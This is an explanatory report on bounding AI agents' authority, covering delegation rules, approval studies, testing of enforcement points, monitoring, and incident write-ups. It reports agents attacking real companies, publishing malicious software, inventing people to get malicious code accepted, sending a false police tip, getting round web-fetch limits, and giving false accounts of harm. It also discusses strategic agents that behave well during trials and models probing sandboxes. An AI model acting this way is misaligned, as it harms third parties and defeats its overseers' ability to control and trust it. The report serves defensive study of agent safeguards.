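The rule that authority may shrink but never grow as it passes from one party to the next prevents this, provided that it covers sub-agents too. Ferreira (2026), in *When Intelligence Becomes Agency*, extends it to cases where several parties have set firm limits. The agent may then do only what all of them allow:

$$\mathcal{B}^{\text{allowed}} = \bigcap_{p \in \mathcal{P}} \mathcal{B}_p.$$

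The set $\mathcal{B}_p$ contains the actions that party $p$ permits, and $\mathcal{P}$ contains every party whose limits bind the agent, including those further up the chain. For example, the finance director might set the maximum grant, the accounts manager might set up the invoice agent, and the invoice agent might start a sub-agent to pay the stationery firm.

| Who grants | What they grant | What the recipient may do |
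|---|---|---|
| Finance director, to the accounts manager | Pay any registered supplier up to €500 | Pay any registered supplier up to €500 |
| Accounts manager, to the invoice agent | Pay registered office suppliers up to €300 | Pay registered office suppliers up to €300 |
| Invoice agent, to the sub-agent | Pay S-114 up to €400 | Pay S-114 up to €300 |

The invoice agent tried to let its sub-agent make payments of up to €400, but its own limit was €300. The €300 limit applies to the sub-agent only if the enforcement point itself calculates the intersection of the grant and the invoice agent's permissions. If it accepted the grant as written, the sub-agent could make larger payments than its parent. The rule limits each payment, not the total, so several sub-agents would still need a shared budget.

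The maximum grant also puts a bound on approvals. Let $M$ be the maximum grant, $L$ the list for the current task and $U_t$ everything that people have approved by time $t$. The enforcement point allows

$$A_t = M \cap (L \cup U_t).$$

The agent stays within $M$ however many requests people approve. In the example, the accounts manager could approve a payment of €450 but not one of €620, and the software shouldn't request approval for the larger one.

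Ferreira also distinguishes an instruction from a change in authority. If the finance director tells the agent to pay a bill of €4,800, the instruction doesn't raise the cap. To raise it, the director has to amend the recorded grant through the same act of authorisation that created it. Ferreira also lets the agent learn from experience to work better within its limits, but not to change them. The paper is theoretical and has no experiments, so it describes how a system should behave without showing that operators can make one behave that way.

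### What people do when an agent asks

Each approval lets the agent do something that the list alone would not. *From Delegation to Action Approval* (Wu, Wermke and colleagues, 2026) reports a survey of 203 developers who use coding agents, comparing how carefully they check an agent's code with how carefully they check its actions. Checking the code isn't enough, because a command can delete data or expose a password without leaving a trace in the finished program. Of the developers surveyed, 64% said they often approved at least one of seven types of action without close review. By type, the share ranged from 21% for reading passwords and other sensitive files to 36% for using the internet or outside tools.

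Among the 105 developers who carefully reviewed most or all of an agent's code, 61% often approved some type of action without close review, compared with 67% of the others, a gap that could easily be chance. Developers who knew of a security incident or worrying practice involving agents were more likely to do this than the rest (70% compared with 43%), and the difference remained after adjusting for how often and how long they had used agents. Wu and colleagues suggest that some of these developers may watch the agent at work and interrupt it instead.

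The survey relied on volunteers' memories of their habits, and nobody observed their approvals. It took place only once, so it can't show that knowing about incidents makes people careless. It also had no questions about allowlists. A developer who has already blocked every dangerous command can reasonably approve the rest with little review, and the survey results can't always distinguish that developer from a reckless one. However, developers who gave their agents more freedom were no more likely to use other safeguards, which is some evidence against the explanation that they had already blocked the dangerous commands.

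Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026) studied how people make these decisions in *Let the Agent Do It?*, interviewing 18 software practitioners and then surveying 115, of whom 107 answered questions about permissions. About 48% said they read requests carefully, 34% skimmed them and 21% approved them by default. About 77% looked more closely at requests to write, delete or gain higher privileges, and 62% would never grant access to sensitive data. But a third had become less careful over time, and one interviewee said they would not read anything if a deadline were three hours away.

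Salerno and colleagues conclude that software shouldn't treat repeated approval as a stable preference. Someone who clicks "allow" fifty times may be tired or in a hurry. If the software learns from those clicks and starts approving actions on the person's behalf, permissions given in that state can become permanent.

Refusals can be ambiguous too. Another interviewee refused several requests, after which the agent stopped asking and continued another way. The interviewee couldn't tell whether the new approach respected the refusals. Refusing one command doesn't block other ways to get the same effect, so an operator who objects to the effect has to make sure that nothing on the list can produce it.

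This study also relies on what volunteers say about themselves. Recruitment through contacts and online forums may have attracted people with strong views, and the survey offered ready-made answers drawn from the interviews. The study can't show how often a careless approval led to harm.

Zhong and colleagues collected 290 public reports, dating from February 2024 to March 2026, of agents misusing their access to files. Of these, 158 described actual harm, 49 demonstrated an attack and 83 described a weakness. The researchers labelled 100 reports by hand, then had an agent label all 290 and reviewed its work. They judged that user review had contributed to the problem in 105 reports. Automatic approval, which users call "YOLO mode", was involved in 80 of those reports, and a prompt that didn't tell the user enough was involved in 31, with some reports involving both.

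An uninformative prompt can mislead even a careful reader. A request to run `python3 setup.py` looks routine, but a user who approves it allows whatever code is in that file to run.

The 290 reports can't be used to estimate a failure rate, because people rarely post about the times when automatic approval did no harm or a prompt prevented harm. The 80 cases also don't show that prompts would have helped, because a user who finds prompts tiresome enough to switch them off might have approved the harmful action anyway. User review was the least common of the three sources of failure the researchers counted. Faults in the software around the model contributed to 218 reports, and the model's own mistakes to 168.

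An agent that can keep asking has an advantage over a reviewer who has to refuse every time. In the experiment by Hossain and colleagues, people with the clearest screen still approved 24.2% of harmful requests. If an agent makes five harmful requests and each has that chance of success, the probability that a person approves at least one is

$$1 - (1 - 0.242)^5 \approx 0.75.$$

Real requests aren't independent, since a reviewer may become suspicious or tired. But the operator can easily limit the problem by having the enforcement point stop forwarding requests after the second or third refusal.

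### Asking less often

Isolating the agent and letting people approve results instead of commands both reduce the number of prompts. Zhong and colleagues built a file system, YoloFS, that holds an agent's changes in a separate layer until the user accepts them. It interrupts the user only when the agent tries to reach a file that needs a decision, and the prompt names the file and the operation. On 112 routine tasks, agents succeeded 99% of the time, as often as without YoloFS, and users had fewer interruptions. On 11 tasks with hidden side effects, agents noticed and reversed the damage in 8. In the other 3, the changes stayed in the separate layer for the user to accept or reject.

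This works for files because software can restore them. It can't recall a leaked password, and a similar layer for payments would have to hold the money until someone approved the payment.

Asking users to write rules in advance may not help much. Salerno and colleagues describe an experiment by Yan in which 113 people supervised a simulated day of an agent's actions. The participants' own rules blocked less overreach than approving each action or having a model review them. Participants had set most of their rules to "ask", which postponed the decision until the agent made a request, and they then approved most of the actions that went too far. This is a reason not to leave the list to each user, but it is weaker evidence against a list that a specialist writes for a whole department, particularly if that list refuses the worst actions outright.

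### Whether authority should depend on evidence

Zhong and colleagues conclude that policies fixed in advance don't suit agents whose needs change from task to task. They link 130 reports to rigid policies. One user of Cursor, a coding tool, switched off delete protection so the agent could clear up duplicate files, and the agent later deleted 90% of the project. This is a serious objection to a list that nobody can change, but the 130 reports also include policies that were too permissive from the start, such as default settings that let an agent overwrite anything in a project. Those policies call for a tighter list, whether or not it can change.

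Shajari proposes that an agent's authority should depend on current evidence that it is reliable, and calls this assurance-conditioned authorization. The operator declares a maximum, and the authority in force at time $t$ is

$$A_{\text{eff}}^{(t)} = F(A_{\max}, X_t, E_t^*, C_t, P), \qquad A_{\text{eff}}^{(t)} \preceq A_{\max}.$$

$X_t$ is the state of the agent and its surroundings, $E_t^*$ is the evidence that is valid and relevant to that state, $C_t$ contains the claims this evidence supports, and $P$ is the policy for turning claims into permissions. The symbol $\preceq$ means "no more permissive in any respect".

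Evidence can remain valid but stop being relevant when conditions change. If a company has tested a trading agent only in calm markets, the results don't support letting it trade alone during a crash. In Shajari's test of this case, the declared maximum was $30,000 and the policy allowed orders of up to $10,000. When the simulated market left the tested conditions, the system cut the limit to $1,000, withdrew live trading and required human approval. It restored the agent's authority when the market returned to normal.

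Cutting an agent's authority has little effect if the agent can still use earlier approvals. Shajari cites security guidance describing a purchasing agent that kept acting under an old approval after its user's spending limit was lowered. The trading system therefore gives each change of authority a new version number. In another test, it approved an order under version 1, then refused it because version 2 had taken effect.

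All these tests used prepared scenarios in one simulated trading system, and the same research effort produced the framework, the software and the tests. The tests show that software can reduce and restore authority as designed. None of them covered the more disputed part of the idea, in which an agent starts with little authority and earns more.

The case for letting an agent earn authority comes from ordinary employment. New staff get small, supervised tasks, then more responsibility as they prove reliable. Shajari would require evidence from sources that the agent doesn't control. If $Q(A)$ is the set of requests that authority $A$ permits, then

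$$Q(A_{\text{new}}) \setminus Q(A_{\text{old}}) \neq \varnothing \;\Rightarrow\; \text{the agent has met the promotion requirements}.$$

In words, a change that permits even one new request has to satisfy the operator's rules for promotion.

The obvious objection is that a strategic agent could behave well in order to gain authority. Paying bills correctly is the invoice agent's job, so a long run of correct payments costs such an agent nothing. Suppose an operator thinks a new agent has a 69% chance of being reliable, a 30% chance of being error-prone and a 1% chance of being strategic. An error-prone agent gets one payment in 50 wrong, and the other two make no mistakes during a trial of 200 payments. After a perfect trial,

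$$P(\text{strategic}) = \frac{0.01}{0.01 + 0.69 + 0.30 \times 0.98^{200}} \approx 1.4\%.$$

After the trial, the chance that the agent is error-prone has fallen from 30% to about 0.7%, but the chance that it is strategic has risen slightly, because the trial does not help detect strategic agents.

Shajari concedes that an agent able to tell tests from real work may behave differently in each, and leaves this to future research. *Are You Still the Agent I Authorized?* (2026), which also lets agents earn authority up to a fixed maximum, accepts that an agent may be able to fake evidence of its competence, but no evidence can raise the maximum. Letting earned authority expire doesn't reduce the worst case, since an agent can earn it again by behaving the same way.

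Operators can therefore choose the maximum grant as if the agent already had all of it. If a hostile agent could do unacceptable damage with payments of €500, a trial period at €50 doesn't make €500 safe. If the company can tolerate the damage, the trial is still worthwhile because it catches error-prone agents while their mistakes are cheap. This is harder with a coding agent because, as *Are You Still the Agent I Authorized?* points out, no general method can compute the full authority of an agent that may run arbitrary commands.

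Automatic cuts also let an attacker stop an agent from working by producing bad evidence about it. Shajari calls this an authority-denial attack. For the invoice agent, it would cause late payments, which are usually easier to fix than stolen ones. It therefore makes sense to let software narrow the agent's authority automatically but require a person to raise the maximum.

### When the agent can influence its operators

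A maximum grant lasts only until someone with the power to change it does so. Stix and colleagues warn that highly capable future systems might manipulate poorly informed users into granting more permissions, though they ran no experiment to test this. An agent can also obtain access just by asking, without any plan to manipulate anyone. Microsoft's repair agent got a researcher to renew its login, and it seems only to have been trying to finish its task.

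An agent can also influence the person deciding by describing a bill as urgent, or by making its request while the only person on duty is busy. In 11% of the reports where Zhong and colleagues could tell how the agent reacted to harm, the agent gave a false account, such as invented test results. The person deciding should therefore rely mainly on facts from the enforcement point, such as the exact call, the rule that blocked it and the further calls that a change would permit, rather than on the agent's explanation.

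Suppose prices have risen and the accounts manager wants to raise the maximum payment from €500 to €800 for a month. The company could combine four safeguards.

| Safeguard | How it works here | How it could fail |
|---|---|---|
| Changes outside the session | The manager proposes the new cap in a system that the agent can't use | The manager repeats what the agent said |
| A separate approver | The finance director has to agree, and the agent can't email the director | Both people rely on the agent's summary of unpaid bills |
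| A delay | The new cap takes effect after two working days | Nobody looks at it again in that time |
| Expiry | The cap returns to €500 after a month | Renewing it becomes a routine click |

The second safeguard requires a change to the agent's own list, which currently lets it email anyone in the staff directory. The delay is most useful against persuasion that depends on urgency. The company can accept the delay because a clerk can pay the bill by hand in a genuine emergency. An operator with no such alternative will feel pressure to widen the list during an emergency, when the delay matters most.

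Approvals below the maximum can be quicker because they can't take the agent past a limit the operator has already accepted. Only raising the maximum requires the full procedure, and this should be rare enough that people take it seriously.

None of these safeguards would reliably stop a system that was far better at persuasion than the people approving its permissions. Adding more approvers won't help much if they all learn about the agent's work from the agent. The company can make persuasion harder by having an organisation that the agent can't contact enforce part of the limit. For example, if the bank also refuses payments above €500, raising the cap requires convincing the bank as well.

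### Commercial pressure

Operators have reasons to widen the list even if the agent never tries to influence them. Stix and colleagues point out that limiting a system's permissions also limits its usefulness, and they expect the economic and strategic incentives for broad permissions to grow as systems become more capable. They think it implausible that society will resist this pressure, and they think some systems will eventually have enough access to cause a loss of control once something goes wrong. Their argument is theoretical, and they don't estimate how likely any particular scenario is.

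Current products differ in how much they allow for the sake of convenience. Of the six coding agents that Zhong and colleagues compared, three let the agent's built-in tools change any file in the project by default, while the other three asked first. Users also push for convenience. One practitioner whom Salerno and colleagues interviewed complained that having to click something every ten seconds defeated the point of working faster.

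But customers also want limits. Wu and colleagues asked developers what would make them willing to give agents more autonomy. Of the 175 usable answers, 66% mentioned reliability, and 59% mentioned firm limits, a clear view of what the agent does, or a way to undo its mistakes. One developer wanted to decide exactly what an agent could touch "without having to supervise every action". Firm limits give such customers a reason to delegate more work, so a company that sells agents can profit from providing them.

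Much of the pressure to widen the list is less visible than a sales decision. People ask for new permissions to solve immediate problems, but nobody complains about permissions the agent no longer needs. If additions expire by default, whoever wants to keep one has to ask for it again, and the operator can refuse to renew any that the agent hasn't used. That requires a record of the agent's actions, but only 20% of the developers in the survey by Wu and colleagues said they logged or audited them.

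## Checking that the limit holds before and during operation

The operator has to test the limit before the agent starts, because a forbidden payment appears in the log only after the money has gone. For the invoice agent, this means comparing the rules in the enforcement point with the written list, sending the enforcement point calls it should refuse, and looking for ways to reach the bank without going through it. Once the agent is running, somebody has to monitor it and review the log, which can also reveal that the limit isn't working.

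### Comparing the running rules with the written list

The finance director approves a written list, but the enforcement point follows whatever rules someone last loaded into it. The two can differ because an engineer raised the cap during a test and forgot to lower it, or because an update failed to load. The operator should export the rules from the running enforcement point and have a program compare them with the approved list:

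```
approved:  allow pay_supplier when amount_eur <= 500
running:   allow pay_supplier when amount_eur <= 5000
```

People easily miss an extra zero in a long file. If the approved and running versions express the same rule differently, a logic solver like the one in *Progent* can check that the running version allows nothing that the approved one forbids.

The comparison also has to cover what surrounds the enforcement point, including the tools and credentials on the agent's machine, the addresses it can reach and the people who can edit the rules. Even with a correct settings file, the limit may not be in force, because by default Claude Code runs commands without its sandbox if the sandbox fails to start.

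### Sending forbidden calls without the model

A tester can check the limit by writing requests for forbidden payments by hand and sending them from the agent's machine, along the route that the agent's own calls take. This is quicker than waiting for the model to request a forbidden payment, which a well-trained model may never do.

The invoice agent's rules set six conditions for a payment: a registered supplier, an amount above zero, an amount within the cap, room in the daily budget, no unconfirmed edit and an unexpired list. The tester needs one call that meets all six conditions and six more that each break exactly one. A call that breaks two conditions can hide a fault. For example, a request to pay €4,800 to an unregistered supplier will fail even if someone has deleted the cap.

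Some faults appear only in particular circumstances, so the tester needs a few more cases.

| Test | Correct result | Fault that a wrong result would reveal |
|---|---|---|
| Pay €500.00, then €500.01 | Allow, then refuse | The cap is slightly off |
| Pay the amount "4.800", sent as text | Refuse | The check and the bank may read the amount differently |
| Change a supplier's bank account | Refuse | The agent can edit fields that aren't on the list |
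| Send two payments of €300 at once, with €400 of the budget left | Allow only one | The check compares both payments with the old total |
| Call a tool that the software's maker added last week | Refuse | The rules cover tools that nobody has reviewed |
| Pay €320 while the checking service restarts | Refuse | Calls go through whenever the check is down |

The tester should use a test account at the bank and look at what arrives there, because a payment can go through despite an error message. The tests also have to include calls that the enforcement point should allow, because one that refused every call would pass all the other tests.

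### Looking for other routes

An enforcement point can answer every request it receives correctly even if the agent can bypass it. An ordinary script on the agent's machine can test for this by trying to open an outside website, contact the bank directly, read the bank credential, change the rules and stop the checking service, all of which should fail.

A script tries only the routes that somebody has thought of, but the model itself can search for others. Anthropic asks outside organisations to run such a search when they test its unreleased models with reduced cybersecurity safeguards (*Improving our alignment and security efforts*, 2026). The model looks for weaknesses in the sandbox's configuration and then tries to get out, and it must stop and report if it succeeds. People supervise closely, and the search takes place without internet access, ideally inside a second sandbox. Anthropic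 recommends searching at length, since an evaluation may involve thousands of runs.

A more capable model helps the operator here because it may find a flaw that people missed. If it finds nothing, the operator learns less than from a refused call, because the model may not have tried hard, or may have found a way out and not reported it.

### What 300 clean runs are worth

The enforcement point returns the same result for the same call in the same state, so a tester who has seen it reject a call for €500.01 gains little by repeating the test. A model's behaviour varies from run to run, so each trial is only a sample of it.

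Suppose the operator gives the invoice agent 300 independent trial runs, and the agent never attempts a forbidden payment. If $p$ is the probability of a violation in one run, the probability of 300 clean runs is $(1-p)^{300}$. Setting this to 5% gives the 95% upper bound on $p$:

$$(1-p)^{300} = 0.05 \;\Rightarrow\; p = 1 - 0.05^{1/300} \approx 0.0099.$$

The results are therefore compatible with a violation rate of almost 1%, or about 100 violations in 10,000 runs. To lower this upper bound to one in 10,000, the operator would need about 30,000 clean runs.

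Even that bound holds only if the runs are independent and the model behaves the same way in operation as in testing. A model that behaves well whenever it suspects a test could complete 30,000 trials without a failure and still have any failure rate in operation.

These trials also don't test the enforcement point. If the agent never requested a forbidden payment, the enforcement point never had to refuse one, and the results would have been the same with it switched off. The trials still show how well the agent does its job and how it uses the actions on its list.

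### A limit that existed only in the prompt

If nobody tests the connection, a model can have internet access without its operators knowing, as happened in a case Anthropic disclosed in July 2026. The company measures its models' hacking ability with capture-the-flag exercises, in which a model has to break into a simulated network and retrieve a hidden piece of data. An outside company, Irregular, built some of the test environments. Claude was told in the prompt that it was in a simulation and had no internet access. It did have access because of a misunderstanding between the two companies, and neither of them knew.

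Anthropic reviewed 141,006 evaluation runs and found six in which Claude had reached the internet and broken into real systems at three organisations. In four of the runs, Claude Opus 4.7 attacked a real company with the same name as its fictional target and got into a database with several hundred rows of the company's data. In another, Claude Mythos 5 published malicious software in a public library, and 15 real systems ran it within about an hour. By the time of its disclosure, Anthropic had reached two of the organisations, and neither had noticed anything.

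The sentence in the prompt was a false description of the environment, not an instruction, and it gave the models a reason to treat every system they could reach as part of the exercise. The prompts also didn't state which systems the models were allowed to attack.

Sampling the runs would have been a poor way to find the problem. A reviewer who picked 300 of the 141,006 runs at random would have had about a 1.3% chance of including any of the six. An ordinary script that tried to open an outside web page from the affected machines would probably have found the open connection on its first attempt.

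### Anthropic's second look at the models' reasoning

In July, Anthropic judged these incidents to be closer to an operational failure than an alignment failure, because the models seemed to believe they were in a simulation. It revised that view in September. By then it had also found a fourth incident, from January, involving an early version of Claude Opus 4.6, which brought the total to seven runs.

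The new assessment found two faults in the models. One was biased reasoning, in which a model interprets evidence in whatever way lets it continue. The other was recklessness, a willingness to do harm in order to finish a narrow task.

Anthropic also restarted the models partway through the recorded runs and changed what they saw. When the changes made it clearer that the environment was real, Mythos 5 acknowledged more risk of harm but mostly carried on, stopping only when the evidence was unambiguous. Separate copies of Mythos 5 that saw each tool result without the earlier context were much more likely to recognise a real system.

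A third model, which Anthropic used only for internal research, stopped its attack when it identified its target as real. When Anthropic restarted that run, the model continued the attack most of the time, so the original decision to stop may have been luck rather than the encouraging sign about newer models that it seemed to be in July.

Opus 4.7 responded better to information about permission. It had recognised that its target was a real company but assumed the exercise included it. When Anthropic added clues that nobody had authorised the attack, it went ahead much less often. Clear wording can therefore reduce violations, but how much depends on the model.

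Anthropic also simulated the Mythos 5 incident. Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action in roughly 80% of runs, compared with roughly 30% for the newer Claude Opus 5 and Claude Mythos 5.1. The two newer models did so only after correctly stating that the environment was simulated. These results can't show how often the newer models would do the same on real systems, and neither could more simulations.

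Anthropic believes the incidents would not have happened if the environments had been isolated as intended. This is plausible, since the models used a connection that was already open. But these runs had no working limit on internet access, so they can't show how often such a limit fails, even by dividing six by 141,006. The incidents are much better evidence that two competent organisations can each believe a limit is in place when it isn't.

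### When the isolation has a flaw

Isolation can also fail because of a flaw in the isolating software, like the one that let OpenAI's models reach the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, in July 2026. Comparing the configuration with the written list wouldn't reveal such a flaw, because the configuration may match what the operator intended.

In response to that disclosure and its own incidents, Anthropic moved its riskiest cybersecurity tests to stronger isolation and had unreleased models try to break out of it. It also ran automated monitors over records of recent internal evaluations. In evaluations that used Anthropic's own sandbox software, the monitors found no case of a model breaking through it to reach forbidden outside resources. They did find that models had exploited various configuration mistakes, though none led to a break-in outside the sandbox.

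This is the closest these disclosures come to evidence that an enforced limit held. It would be stronger if they included the number of models that had seriously tried to get out.

### When the access is too broad

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced AI models, had a different problem in July. According to its *Incident Report*, testers had deliberately given the models internet access to download tools for a hacking exercise. The testers didn't tell the models to use the internet only for that purpose, and they had no monitoring designed for the exercise.

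Across 122 runs with seven models, AISI found 10 in which an agent acted against real people or organisations without authorisation, and counted 19 such actions. According to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026), Mythos 5 took such actions in nine of its 43 runs. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol did so in one of 35.

In the most serious case, an agent tried to add malicious code to a public software project and invented several people to persuade the project's maintainer to accept it. The maintainer refused. AISI found no resulting harm, but it acknowledges that in several cases there was no technical barrier to stop the agent, so the outcome depended on people being alert.

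The agents were trying to solve the exercise. In some runs, a mistake in the prompt led them to believe that no permitted solution existed. The mistake explains only part of their behaviour, since some agents went beyond the exercise even when they had the instructions they needed.

One agent also left public messages explaining how to reuse accounts it had created, and later agents found and used them. The 122 runs were therefore not independent, so the usual confidence interval formula doesn't apply to the 10 bad runs. An operator who runs many copies of an agent has to check whether the copies can leave messages for one another, even if each has its own sandbox.

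AISI had a working barrier between the agents and its other systems, but no agent tried to break through it, so the incident is very weak evidence of the barrier's strength. AISI did not limit what the agents could do online. A permitted set that allowed downloads from a few named sites and refused attempts to create accounts or post messages would have been enough for AISI's stated reason for giving internet access. AISI already used detailed network controls in its other evaluations and is now adding them to its hacking exercises. Staff will also have to justify giving an agent internet access.

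Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (9 October 2026) describes milder cases with minimal real-world impact. Claude used a basic software flaw to run commands on a server, submitted a sensitive form on a real website, reached data that required a token or a fee, and got around limits in the tool it used to fetch web pages. Some of the websites belonged to US government agencies.

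Claude Haiku 4.5 sent Philadelphia police a false tip about an unsolved homicide. Fortune's *Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026) reports that the model's task was to invent and perform example tasks on randomly selected web pages. Prokerala's *Anthropic says Claude AI took unintended actions on US government websites* (2026) quotes a sentence from the tip, "I may have information regarding this case." Filling in a form was a natural way to carry out such a task, so this could happen without anyone attacking the model. A rule that let Claude read real pages but submit forms only on test copies would have prevented the false tip.

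The web-fetching cases are more worrying for anyone who relies on enforced limits, because the tool did impose limits and Claude got around them. The tool's rules evidently left another way to reach the same content. A tester should therefore check whether the tool refuses the obvious request and whether the agent can still get the forbidden result by any permitted means.

*Anthropic Says Claude Bypassed Site Limits During Internal Tests* (Southern, 2026) reports that Anthropic's immediate response was to cut off live web access for its internal evaluations. This was simpler than refining the rules.

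### What Anthropic now requires of testers

In August, Anthropic admitted that it had been "largely relying on a single layer of defense", the configuration of the test environment. It paused outside cybersecurity evaluations of its unreleased models, then resumed them under required practices that it also follows internally. These practices apply to tests with reduced safeguards, but each addresses a failure that could also affect other agents.

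| Practice | Failure that it addresses |
|---|---|
| Give the agent no internet access by default | Agents in both Irregular's and AISI's tests could reach real systems |
| Verify the configuration before every evaluation | Neither Anthropic nor Irregular knew that the connection was open |
| State the limits as instructions | The July prompts contained a false claim about the environment |
| Confirm that the task has a permitted solution | Some agents went outside the exercise when they couldn't complete it |
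| Monitor each run live, and end it if the agent leaves its scope | The July runs and the one from January each had 10 to 34 hours of active work, and nobody stopped them |

Anthropic's example of how to word a limit is "You should not access the internet" instead of "You do not have internet access". The first wording gives the model an instruction to stay offline even if the isolation fails. The operator still needs to block the connection.

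For tests that need the internet, Anthropic will work with the evaluators to decide whether they can reliably detect and halt a run that goes beyond its scope. This replaces an enforced limit with a monitor, which has to detect a bad action quickly enough to stop it.

The practice of confirming that a task has a permitted solution also applies to ordinary work. In the January incident, the early version of Opus 4.6 broke into outside systems after it was unable to abort its task. To address this problem, refused invoices go to the accounts queue under the invoice agent's list. The operator should test that the queue works, because an agent that can neither pay an invoice nor pass it on has more reason to look for another way to pay it.

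### Monitoring and reviewing the log

Tests before release can miss behaviour that appears only in longer use. The Institute for Security and Technology's *What Anthropic’s Mythos Preview Tells Us About AI Loss of Control Risk* notes that Anthropic gave an earlier model, Mythos Preview, a 24-hour alignment review before wider internal use, but the most concerning behaviour emerged only during that use. The institute concludes that testing beforehand is necessary, but developers should rely more on gradual deployment, live monitoring and repeated authorisation.

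Anthropic has since built a live monitor for its own evaluations. If a model aggressively probes its environment, tries to escape or unexpectedly gets internet access, the monitor blocks the action before the tool runs, ends the task and alerts a person. The monitor is a trained classifier, so it can make mistakes.

Anthropic tested several monitors on the three incidents it had disclosed in July. The new live monitors caught the behaviour reliably, and the classifiers that screen a released model, Claude Fable 5, would have blocked all three incidents. The classifiers that check autonomous actions in products such as Claude Code would have blocked two. A monitor that reads the model's written reasoning after the run missed the Mythos 5 incident because that reasoning led it to treat the environment as simulated. Anthropic already understood these incidents, so the monitors may do worse on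 a new kind of failure.

The invoice agent's operator can avoid being misled in this way by monitoring facts that don't depend on the agent's explanation. If the agent's machine tries to contact any address except the proxy's, the software should end the run, whatever reason the agent gives. The operator can also schedule a forbidden test call every hour, such as a payment of €500.01 to a test supplier. If the enforcement point allows the call, the software should stop the agent.

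Logs are hard to review thoroughly. Anthropic's first search for incidents relied on an AI agent and missed a group of runs that also had internet access. The company noticed the gap only while gathering records for METR, an independent evaluator. Its second search covered about 481 million records. In that search, an initial scan flagged 9.2 million records with signs of internet access, such as web addresses, and Claude reviewed those. The second search found the four known incidents again and no others of similar severity.

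A company with one invoice agent can review the enforcement point's log more easily by comparing it with the bank statement. If the log shows 40 payments and the statement shows 41, either the payment program has paid a bill twice or somebody has found another route to the bank. The comparison works because the bank keeps its own record, which the agent can't edit.

The operator should repeat the earlier checks after any change to the list, the tools or the network. Replacing the model doesn't change how the enforcement point responds to calls, so the hand-written calls should give the same results as before. But the new model may find other routes that the old one missed, so the operator should have it search for them under supervision before it gets access to real payments.
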